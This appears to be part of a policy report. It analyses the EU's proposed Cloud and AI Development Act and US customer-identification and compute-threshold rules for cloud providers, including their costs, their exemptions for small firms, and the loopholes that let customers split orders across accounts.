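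| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned cloud qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU; the provider assesses itself | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well; outside audit; safeguards against foreign access, cutoffs and sanctions | Perhaps |
| 3 | EU ownership and control; staff with EU citizenship | Only if the Commission recognizes the United States |
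| 4 | EU ownership and control without exceptions; control over all software | No |

Every cloud a public body uses would need at least level 1, with narrow exceptions. Member states would have a year to decide which public activities affect "public order" and need a higher level. A body that had to change clouds would then have at most 12 months to do it.

Level 2 matters most to American companies. Around a fifth of public-sector workloads would fall there, according to the Irish law firm William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*. An American-owned provider would have to demonstrate that its measures prevent foreign countries from accessing customer data. How auditors interpret this requirement could decide who wins a large part of the public market. A strict interpretation would rule Microsoft out, given Carniaux's answer, but a lenient one might accept a service that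 European staff run and for which customers hold the encryption keys.

That ambiguity may explain why people in Brussels disagree about what the proposal does. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) reports that an association representing large American technology companies called it a "progressive market shutdown", while a Euractiv article described the Commission as keen to keep the Americans' support. Both statements appeared before anyone had audited a provider.

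The Commission could recognize a foreign country for level 3 only if the country met six conditions. For example, the country must not be able to force a provider to disrupt service or to apply sanctions that European law doesn't accept, and it must keep its own market open to European cloud providers. William Fry concluded that the CLOUD Act in practice prevents an American company acting alone from qualifying for this level. Ventures like S3NS would have a better chance because their owners are European.

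### Small providers and the new rules

The Commission wants the proposal to help smaller European clouds, and it set a goal of awarding at least 25% of public cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized firms. But to reach level 2 or above, those firms would have to pay for an independent audit and have it reviewed every year. Most of that cost is fixed, so a hypothetical €50,000 audit would equal 2.5% of revenue for a host with €2 million in sales but a negligible share of Amazon's.

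The audits could still save money for a firm that wants to sell in several countries, because one audit would be valid across the EU. A host that sells only to nearby towns would not benefit. It could stay at level 1, where it would assess itself, but it would lose any customers whose work required a higher level.

Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecommunications operators, sees another risk of concentration in CADA's proposed zones, where data-center projects would get faster permits. The group fears that a few large companies would take most of the benefit. Its members have a commercial interest in this complaint, since they would prefer help converting their own telephone exchanges into small data centers. Even so, large companies are better placed to build a new site as soon as a zone opens.

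### Where the proposal stands

CADA is not yet law. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing of November 18, lists it as legislation in progress. Members of Parliament presented a report on it a week earlier, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and Parliament still has to agree on a text with the member states.

It is still unclear how far the rules will apply to private companies. The Commission's version would let those in critical sectors such as energy and health assess their own clouds, and would let the Commission require them to do so later. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that telecom operators welcomed the direction of Parliament's draft but warned against imposing mandatory rules on private companies in critical sectors. If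 Parliament and the member states extended the rules to those companies, American cloud providers could lose much more business than government contracts alone.

### Market shares and public bodies that moved

European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed flat since, according to the Commission. Three non-EU hyperscalers together have more than 70%. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers' revenue had roughly tripled since 2017, while the market had grown about sixfold.

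European providers' market share began falling before the CLOUD Act and kept falling for four years after it. On balance, European customers moved toward American clouds while American legal powers over their data became clearer. Fear of those powers may have slowed the shift and may help explain why the decline stopped in 2022. But European providers could also have kept their share because their remaining customers were the least likely to switch.

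Some public bodies have moved away from American suppliers. By October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had switched more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to open-source programs. Denmark's digital ministry and the French city of Lyon announced similar plans that year. These cases mostly concern office software, so they are weak evidence of whether governments will rent servers from non-American companies.

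France's national health database shows how slowly a cloud customer can switch providers. The government put it on Microsoft's cloud and promised in 2020 to transfer it within about two years, but was still looking for a new host in mid-2025. After the EU's data protection supervisor found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the rules, the Commission kept Microsoft but changed the contract and its settings. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

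In autumn 2025, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package backed by the German government. The United States had sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account and switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court's decision is a clear case of diversion from a US provider, but the court was reacting to sanctions that could cut off its service, and no identity check or report was involved.

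### What sovereignty would cost buyers

The Commission's analysis found that sovereign clouds usually cost 10% to 30% more than standard ones, according to Brandsit's *The European cloud after the summer holidays*. A January 2026 comparison of six services found that Amazon's sovereign cloud cost an average of about 15% more than its ordinary Frankfurt region. The sovereign cloud is still not immune from American law, because Amazon owns it too.

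Moving may cost more than the higher price. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives these estimates from the impact assessment:

| Public body | Cost over five years | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small, such as a medium-sized municipality | €4.7 million to €6 million | €1 million |
| Medium, such as a national agency | €7.3 million to €8.6 million | €1.6 million |
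| Large, such as a ministry | €16.6 million to €18.6 million | €3.5 million |

The municipality would transfer only about 30% of its systems. A 15% premium would add €1 million a year to its costs only if it bought nearly €7 million of cloud services annually. Few medium-sized towns spend that much, so for most of them the one-time work of moving is probably the larger obstacle.

These estimates are rough. The impact assessment called the cost of migrating existing cloud systems "more difficult to estimate" because circumstances vary. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, asked for migration costs to be included in the summary table because they affect the total. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) nevertheless describes costs and benefits only in words, and concludes that the benefits exceed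 the costs.

A public body could also avoid the requirements if complying made a service disproportionately expensive. If a 20% premium counted as disproportionate, many bodies could keep their American provider. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) predicts that some authorities will delay moving to any cloud until they know which level they need, which would reduce sales for both American and European providers.

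### How far public buying can shift the market

The Commission wants to double European providers' share to 30%. Purchases that require a European owner would probably contribute little to that, as a simple formula shows:

**shift in market share = public share of cloud spending × share of public work that needs a European owner × share of that work now with non-European providers**

If public bodies account for 20% of European cloud spending, 10% of their work needs level 3 or 4, and non-European providers now have 85% of that work, the shift would be 1.7 percentage points. These figures are invented, but the Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels. It also expects private companies in regulated industries to imitate public buyers, but reaching 30% would take a great deal of imitation.

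Public buyers would also have to favor European technology when buying innovative cloud and AI services. The Commission suggests giving up to 15 points out of 120 for this and calls the criterion "ancillary and not decisive", but it could decide a close contest. Suppose price counts for 50 points, the cheapest bid gets all of them, and a bid that costs 25% more gets 40. If the more expensive bid came from a European company that earned 15 points for added value, and its American rival earned 5, the two would tie. The criterion could offset most of the premium that sovereign clouds charge.

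In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market, partly because so few public activities would count as matters of public order. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), Peters, writing for the technology trade group CCIA, warns instead that the act could severely fragment the market. Irion and Warso's forecast is more convincing for ordinary public services, where an American cloud could qualify at level 1, while CCIA's is more convincing for defense and police work, where the highest levels would exclude American providers.

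Even a level 4 cloud would depend on American chips, because the Commission left hardware out of the ownership criteria. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* argues that Europe can't realistically insulate itself from foreign supply chains for advanced chips and AI models. A Paris neocloud with only European shareholders would still need Nvidia's processors, so the US government could restrict it through export licensing even if it could not demand the company's data.

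### Whether American compute rules were a cause

Comparing dates rules out some explanations. The American steps that matter here are President Trump's order of January 2021 and the Commerce proposal of January 2024:

| European step | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SecNumCloud introduced | 2016 | Before both |
| Member states' joint declaration on a European cloud | October 2020 | Three months before the order |
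| SecNumCloud ownership limits | March 2022 | Between the two |
| Immunity requirement in EUCS drafts | 2022 | Between the two |
| Immunity requirement dropped | March 2024 | Just after the proposal |
| Cloud Sovereignty Framework | October 2025 | After both |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | June 2026 | After both |

Five of the seven steps came after the 2021 order, so timing alone can't rule it out as a cause. The stated reasons are better evidence. France wanted to keep American authorities away from sensitive data, as did supporters of immunity in the EUCS. In justifying CADA's sovereignty rules, the Commission lists foreign laws, disruption, espionage, sanctions, embargoes, political coercion and monopoly pricing, but does not mention customer identity checks or compute reporting.

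Even at level 1 of CADA, a foreign-owned provider must show that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a requirement since 2021, so the condition probably concerns Chinese clouds more than American ones. It suggests that the EU would object to some reporting duties if they created a security risk, though reporting a list of customers is much less dangerous than reporting a list of unrepaired flaws.

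Another condition for level 3 is that a provider's home country must have no measures that impede its supply of state-of-the-art technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a restriction on American chips, may have influenced this condition. It would have put 17 of the 27 EU countries outside the group of close allies, and the Commission objected publicly at the time. The text doesn't cite the rule, but the rule fits the condition well. If there was a connection, Europe was responding to the rule's quotas and licenses.

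American surveillance law best explains the 2022 rules. It explains the later ones less well, because surveillance powers had changed little while the EU went from dropping its immunity requirement to proposing a much wider law. Sanctions and the conflict with the Trump administration had changed more. The court's email trouble came in 2025, and European Parliament Research notes that Washington has increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. CADA's level 2 criteria also explicitly address foreign sanctions.

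But a version of the law was already planned before that conflict. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended a cloud and AI development act in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness. His main concern was economic growth. The proposal awards points for research and manufacturing in Europe, which worry about spying alone would not explain, so industrial policy must be part of the reason for it. Trade conflict and sanctions seem to have made the existing plan more urgent and its security rules stricter.

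A leading American AI model was abruptly suspended in June, nine days after the Commission published CADA. The law firm William Fry thinks this made Europe's dependence much easier to see. The suspension came too late to have prompted the proposal, but it may now be influencing Parliament and could affect the final text.

A final US compute mandate would probably give supporters of these rules another argument, but it could also conflict with the rules. A level 2 provider would have to show that its American owner couldn't make it apply a Commerce ban on a whole country's accounts unless European law accepted the ban. Identity records might also create a conflict if they count as customer data that has to stay in the EU. Such conflicts might be rare, because the 2024 proposal mostly excludes American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

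### Europe's own orders to foreign providers

EU authorities can now demand data stored abroad, much as the EU fears foreign governments will do. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, investigators in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data for a criminal case, wherever the provider stores it. The provider normally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and can face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide revenue. The regulation covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU, so a French court could demand emails that an American company keeps in Virginia.

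The Commission proposed this regulation in April 2018, less than a month after Congress passed the CLOUD Act. EU governments had already asked for faster access to electronic evidence in 2016, so the timing does not show that one law prompted the other. Both laws address the problem that evidence of a crime in one country is often stored on a server in another. Two countries could likewise adopt compute mandates at about the same time because they face the same problem.

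The European regulation is narrower in some ways. It covers only criminal cases and gives intelligence agencies no new powers, and a provider can ask a court to review an order that conflicts with another country's law. Investigators can use it to identify a customer, but only from records the provider already has, and it doesn't require hosts to verify their customers' identities.

European ownership doesn't guarantee immunity from the laws of countries outside the EU. In 2024 a Canadian court ordered the French company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to hand over account data that it kept in France and elsewhere. CADA would require providers at level 2 and above to separate themselves legally and technically from subsidiaries outside the EU. A large European provider that sells worldwide would therefore have to reorganize its business to qualify, while a small host with no foreign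 offices would already meet this requirement.

ComplexDiscovery notes that, from level 2 upward, auditors would also ask providers to identify all their direct and indirect shareholders, up to the ultimate owners. Corporate customers would face a narrower ownership question under the 2024 American proposal.

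## Exemptions, thresholds and safe harbors

The EU's proposed cloud law would let a small host that does only low-risk public work assess itself instead of paying an auditor. A compute mandate could also spare firms some of its duties, on one of four grounds:

| Ground for relief | Example | Who benefits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small size | French labor laws that add duties at 50 employees | Small firms | Attackers can pick exempt hosts, and firms may avoid growing |
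| Type of customer | American customers under the 2024 Commerce proposal | Providers that sell mostly at home | The provider has to find out who is foreign |
| Amount of computing | The cutoff in the November 2026 chip rule | Firms and customers with modest needs | Customers can split their orders |
| Approved conduct | Commerce's exemption for abuse-deterrence programs | Providers that already have security teams | Officials decide who qualifies |

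A safe harbor, by contrast, leaves the duty in place but protects a firm that follows a set list of steps.

### Why Commerce refused to exclude small firms

The Bureau of Industry and Security considered excluding small firms from its 2024 proposal but decided against it because an attacker who rents from a small host can still harm the whole network. This is a good argument for hackers specifically, since a hacker may need only one cheap server and would look for a host that doesn't check who its customers are.

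An exclusion could also have left the rule covering almost no firms. The Bureau's high estimate included 1,812 telecommunications resellers, of which 1,791 have 500 or fewer employees. Excluding firms of that size would have left 21 resellers.

Headcount is a poor measure of a cloud company's size. CoreWeave had 881 employees at the end of 2024, according to its share prospectus, and about $1.9 billion in revenue that year. A neocloud with half as many employees could count as a small business while renting out thousands of AI chips.

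The proposal offered small firms some flexibility. Each provider's customer identification program (CIP) would have to suit its size, products and risks, and the Bureau expected to give firms a year to comply. But a provider founded after the rule took effect would have to certify its program to Commerce before serving its first foreign customer, so it would pay for compliance before earning any foreign revenue.

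### The exemption for abuse-deterrence programs

A provider could avoid the identity checks by showing that it already fights abuse well. It would need a written program for spotting warning signs, such as unusual account activity or a police notice, and responding to them, for example by suspending the account. The program would also require approval from the board or a senior manager, staff training, regular updates and supervision of resellers.

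The provider would then apply to the Commerce Secretary, who would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider had cooperated voluntarily with investigators and whether it had joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data. A successful applicant would no longer need a customer identification program, but it would still have to report foreign customers' large AI training runs.

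The savings would go mainly to large providers. At the Bureau's price of $39 per check, a provider that opens a million foreign accounts a year would save $39 million. A host that opens 1,000 would save $39,000, which might not cover the cost of the program and the application. The consortium was supposed to help smaller providers with tools and expertise, but that help would depend on enough firms joining.

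The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the exemption could cost more than the checks it replaced. It pointed out that the Bureau's list of warning signs included suspicious identity documents, which a provider would see only if it collected documents. But the Bureau offered that list as examples, so a provider could probably rely on other signs.

The coalition's complaint about uncertainty is more convincing. The Bureau set no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure, and the Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time. A provider that lost its exemption would suddenly need the identity system it had chosen not to build. A cautious firm might therefore pay both to qualify for the exemption and to build the identity system.

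Foreign resellers would need their own exemptions. A provider with 200 foreign resellers might have to seek 200 separate findings, so the coalition asked for a provider's exemption to cover all its resellers automatically. That would save a great deal of work but would also exempt resellers whose practices Commerce had never examined.

Approving one firm can also help its competitors. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set quotas for countries such as Malaysia and India, which were neither in the group of close allies nor under a US arms embargo. Each country's quota was about 49,900 H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that a company with national approval would get its own allocation, and its chips would no longer count against the country's quota. If a company planning to install 40,000 chips won approval, smaller buyers in the same country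 would have far more of the quota to share.

### Adopting another provider's program

Under the proposed text, a company could adopt its supplier's customer identification program (CIP) only if it did nothing but resell American cloud services and the supplier agreed. A host that runs its own servers and also resells Amazon's cloud services would not qualify.

The supplier might also compete with the reseller, and so have little reason to help it on generous terms. A reseller that adopted the document would still have to check its customers, so it would save only the cost of writing its own.

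### The safe harbors industry asked for

The coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the proposal. If Commerce went ahead, the coalition asked for several safe harbors for providers whose contracts let them suspend customers for illegal use:

- Services designed and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses would need no CIP.
- For other services, a provider could treat a customer as American on the basis of a US internet address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement.
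- A provider could believe what foreign individuals said about their identity unless it had a specific reason for doubt.
- If a foreign company didn't name its owners, two good-faith requests, repeated every year, would be enough.

It also asked that providers be able to rely on customers' statements about whether they were training a reportable AI model.

The exemption for mass-market services would help small hosts the most. It would also exempt the cheap servers that hackers can rent most easily, so the identity checks would lose much of their purpose.

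The US-address test has a similar weakness. The coalition itself had argued that the checks would fail because attackers can hide their locations and use stolen identities. If so, attackers can use the same methods to appear American.

Still, the test would solve a problem for honest firms. The proposal would exempt accounts held entirely by Americans, but providers would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claimed to be American. If a host had 1,000 new customers, 100 of them foreign, checking only the foreign customers at $39 each would cost $3,900. Checking everyone to find them would cost $39,000, or $390 per foreign customer.

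The coalition cited a precedent for relying on customers' statements, a US rule on television captions that lets distributors trust programmers' certifications unless they know, or should know, that a certification is false. However, a false certification about captions does limited harm, and hackers have a strong incentive to falsely claim to be American.

A technical standard might work better. The Bureau asked whether it would help to refer to the federal digital identity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If Commerce promised not to fine hosts that used a service meeting those guidelines, a small host could buy the service and not have to worry about what counts as a "reasonable belief". Skilled forgers might still get through, but the host would have less reason to refuse lawful customers from unfamiliar countries.

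### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Governments can also set the limit by the amount of computing a customer uses. President Biden's October 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations for training a model. No publicly known model had been trained with that much computing at the time, though leading laboratories have since passed it.

The order set an interim test for foreign cloud customers, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. The training had to exceed 10^26 operations and run on a cluster in a single data center, with fast internal links and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's advertised speed, reaching that peak takes roughly 50,000 chips for 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 for 16-bit.

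These extra conditions left gaps. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would be too small to meet them, but it would reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days if each chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations per second. A company could also spread training over several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023.

A reporting threshold set at a fixed number of operations also becomes a worse guide to risk over time. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Meanwhile, a growing number of ordinary projects exceed it as computing gets cheaper.

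According to Patel and colleagues, the Diffusion Rule's controls on AI models set a limit of 10^26 operations or the amount used to train the largest openly available model, whichever was greater. This would have spared developers whose models were no more advanced than one anyone could download. It would also have let any company raise the limit for everyone by openly releasing a larger model.

### Thresholds measured in chips

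Export rules usually limit hardware. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For Nvidia's H100:

**1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,831 TPP**

Patel and colleagues' figures imply about 60,000 TPP for Nvidia's newer GB300, which gives these equivalents:

| Threshold | TPP | H100 chips | GB300 chips |
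|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: purchases without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 448 |
| Diffusion Rule: shipments that needed advance notice | 3.2 million | 202 | 53 |
| November 2026 rule: computing for Chinese and certain other companies | 12 million | 758 | 200 |

The November limit, which counts linked data centers together, once allowed a fair-sized cluster. It now allows 200 GB300s, which fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. If the next chip had twice the TPP, the limit would fall to 100 chips with the same total computing power. A company that stayed within the limit would fall further behind competitors whose clusters kept growing.

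TPP can also exaggerate progress. Part of the GB300's advantage comes from its speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Patel and colleagues estimated that an H100's real maximum speed is more than 25% below its advertised speed, and thought the rule might encourage chipmakers to advertise more honestly.

Regulators can raise a limit that has become too tight. In October 2023 the United States effectively barred exports to China of data-center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case decisions on some chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. But that change came more than two years later and reflected a new trade policy as well as better chips, so companies can't count on regular adjustments.

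The November limit might still change because the Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster named the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as key issues for companies to raise.

The Diffusion Rule's exception for small purchases would have helped universities, start-ups and small cloud providers that couldn't afford to apply for approval. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that the limit applied to each final recipient in each calendar year. A buyer that spread its purchases over three years could therefore have imported almost 5,100 H100s.

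The exception still involved some paperwork. An excerpt on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, lists a certificate from the buyer, a notice when the buyer reached the annual limit, and advance notice of the larger shipments in the table.

### What a check costs on a large training run

An identity check costs almost nothing compared with a training run of 10^26 operations. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's advertised 16-bit speed, and rents for $2 an hour:

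**10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours**

At $2 each, those hours cost about $139 million. Even at $4,500, the coalition's highest figure, the check would be about 0.003% of that. The share rises as the threshold falls:

| Training operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost | $4,500 check as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69.4 million | $139 million | 0.003% |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | 0.03% |
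| 10^24 | 694,000 | $1.4 million | 0.3% |
| 10^23 | 69,400 | $139,000 | 3% |

For a customer who pays $10 a month, the same check would cost more than 37 years of payments. Any threshold in the table would exempt that customer, since $10 buys only five chip-hours. Even with a threshold of 10^24 operations, a provider would check only customers who spend well over a million dollars.

Delay could cost a large customer far more than the check. If 25,000 chips sat idle for one day while the provider looked into the customer's owners, the lost computing would be worth $1.2 million, about 267 times the price of the check. A provider would normally avoid this by finishing the check during contract negotiations. But a last-minute demand for more documents would be expensive, so clear rules about what a provider must collect matter even to customers who can easily afford the fee.

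The hardware limit in the November rule covers much smaller customers than the 2023 order would have. At the same useful speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Renting them for a year would cost about $13 million, so a $4,500 check would add only 0.03%. The license requirement attached to that limit costs companies far more, as the halted shipments and delayed loans in Southeast Asia suggest.

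### The case for checking only large customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks for customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The government and industry would set a threshold that exempts other developers, and would update it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

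They also argued that rented computing is easier to control than exported chips. A government can't easily take back a chip after a sale, but a cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. If officials trusted that control, they might allow rentals to customers who couldn't buy the chips. In that case, identity checks could bring providers some foreign business.

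Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued against the coalition's view in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They wrote that providers could often distinguish large-scale training from other work, and estimate how much computing it used, from information they mostly already have, without reading the customer's code or data.

A customer billed for 69 million chip-hours could have trained a model above the threshold, but a popular chatbot can use as much computing to answer questions. To tell the difference, the provider would have to look at how the chips communicated or ask the customer. Billing records would help the provider catch some false statements, so a safe harbor for customers' statements about AI training would be less risky if providers had to check them against those records.

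This approach largely avoids the need to check every customer to find out who is exempt. Providers meter each customer's use for billing, so they can see who is near the limit without checking identity documents. Most small hosts would have nobody to check. A neocloud with five large customers would pay $22,500 for five of the most expensive checks, or 0.02% of its revenue if that revenue were $100 million.

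The argument applies only to oversight of AI, however. President Trump's 2021 order concerns hackers, who can do great damage from a ten-dollar server, and a threshold that exempts that server would not stop them. Because Commerce combined the two aims in one proposal, small hosts would have to check foreign customers who could never afford to train a large model.

### Splitting work across accounts

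A customer can avoid a reporting threshold by dividing its work into smaller orders. Criminals do the same with bank deposits, because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the US government. Splitting deposits to avoid these reports is itself a crime, called structuring.

Splitting one training run among very small accounts would be impractical. Buying 10^26 operations in a month would take almost 14 million accounts spending $10 each, but only 139 accounts spending $1 million each. A well-funded company could arrange 139 accounts through subsidiaries and cooperative resellers.

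A low threshold makes it harder to avoid checks by splitting a training run across accounts. If checks began at 10^24 operations per account, a company would need at least 100 unchecked accounts for a run of 10^26. Chips working on the same model also have to exchange data constantly, so a provider might notice 100 supposedly separate customers asking for fast links to one another.

No single provider would notice if a customer used several clouds. Splitting one training run among them would be slow and difficult, but the work of running a finished model is much easier to divide because each group of chips can serve different users. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could in principle rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500, and each data center would stay below the limit if it had no other such customers.

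Limits on purchases have the same weakness. Patel and colleagues called the small-purchase exception a loophole, because smugglers may already be buying in small quantities, and Huawei has used networks of shell companies to obtain restricted technology. Twenty shell companies buying 1,699 H100s each could have acquired almost 34,000 in a year. To catch them, someone would have to find out who owned each buyer, which is the kind of work the exception was meant to avoid.

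### Revenue tests and smaller fines

California combined a computing threshold with a revenue test in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it reserves some duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid these duties by setting up a small subsidiary. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue would still avoid them.

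The EU's AI Act reduces penalties for small firms. The maximum fine for a prohibited use of AI is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower, so a company with €10 million in revenue would face a fine of at most €700,000. The act also lowers some of the fees that small firms pay to have their systems assessed.

Capping the fines in the 2024 Commerce proposal at a small percentage of revenue would help small hosts without exempting anyone from the checks. The proposed fines could make a small host refuse all customers from a country. With the cap, serving those customers might be worth the risk. However, a small fine might not deter a host that makes most of its money from criminals.

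### Firms that stop growing at a threshold

Relief for small firms can discourage them from growing. In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and follow stricter rules on large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies the effect using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

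"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labor laws that take effect at 50 employees cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. In its model, better-managed firms grow larger, and without the laws the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. In the French data, more than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. The estimate is based on the size of that drop and the shortage of firms just above the threshold.

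The harm spread beyond the firms that stopped at 49 employees. Productive firms stayed too small, and workers who might have joined them worked in less productive firms or had no job. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

The jump in the data is hard to explain without the threshold, but the estimated losses depend much more on the model. Firms also reported their own headcounts, so some with more than 49 employees may have underreported. An identity-check duty would probably cost a cloud company much less than the French laws cost an employer, because it wouldn't affect every hiring decision.

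A host's incentive to stay below an exemption threshold depends on how large the cost of complying is relative to the threshold. Suppose Commerce exempted hosts with less than $10 million in sales, complying cost $150,000 a year, and a host earned 10 cents on each extra dollar of sales. A host just below the threshold would need another $1.5 million in sales, or 15% growth, to recover the cost. If it expected to reach only $11 million, it would earn more by turning customers away to stay exempt. With a $500 million threshold like California's, growth of 0.3% would recover the same cost.

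A government can soften the effect by phasing in duties. Under a French law of 2019, some duties apply only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row. Five years would be too long for AI computing, because in that time a neocloud could grow from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands. One year would give a growing host time to connect an identity service to its sign-up page. The largest AI customers could still face checks from the start under a separate computing threshold.
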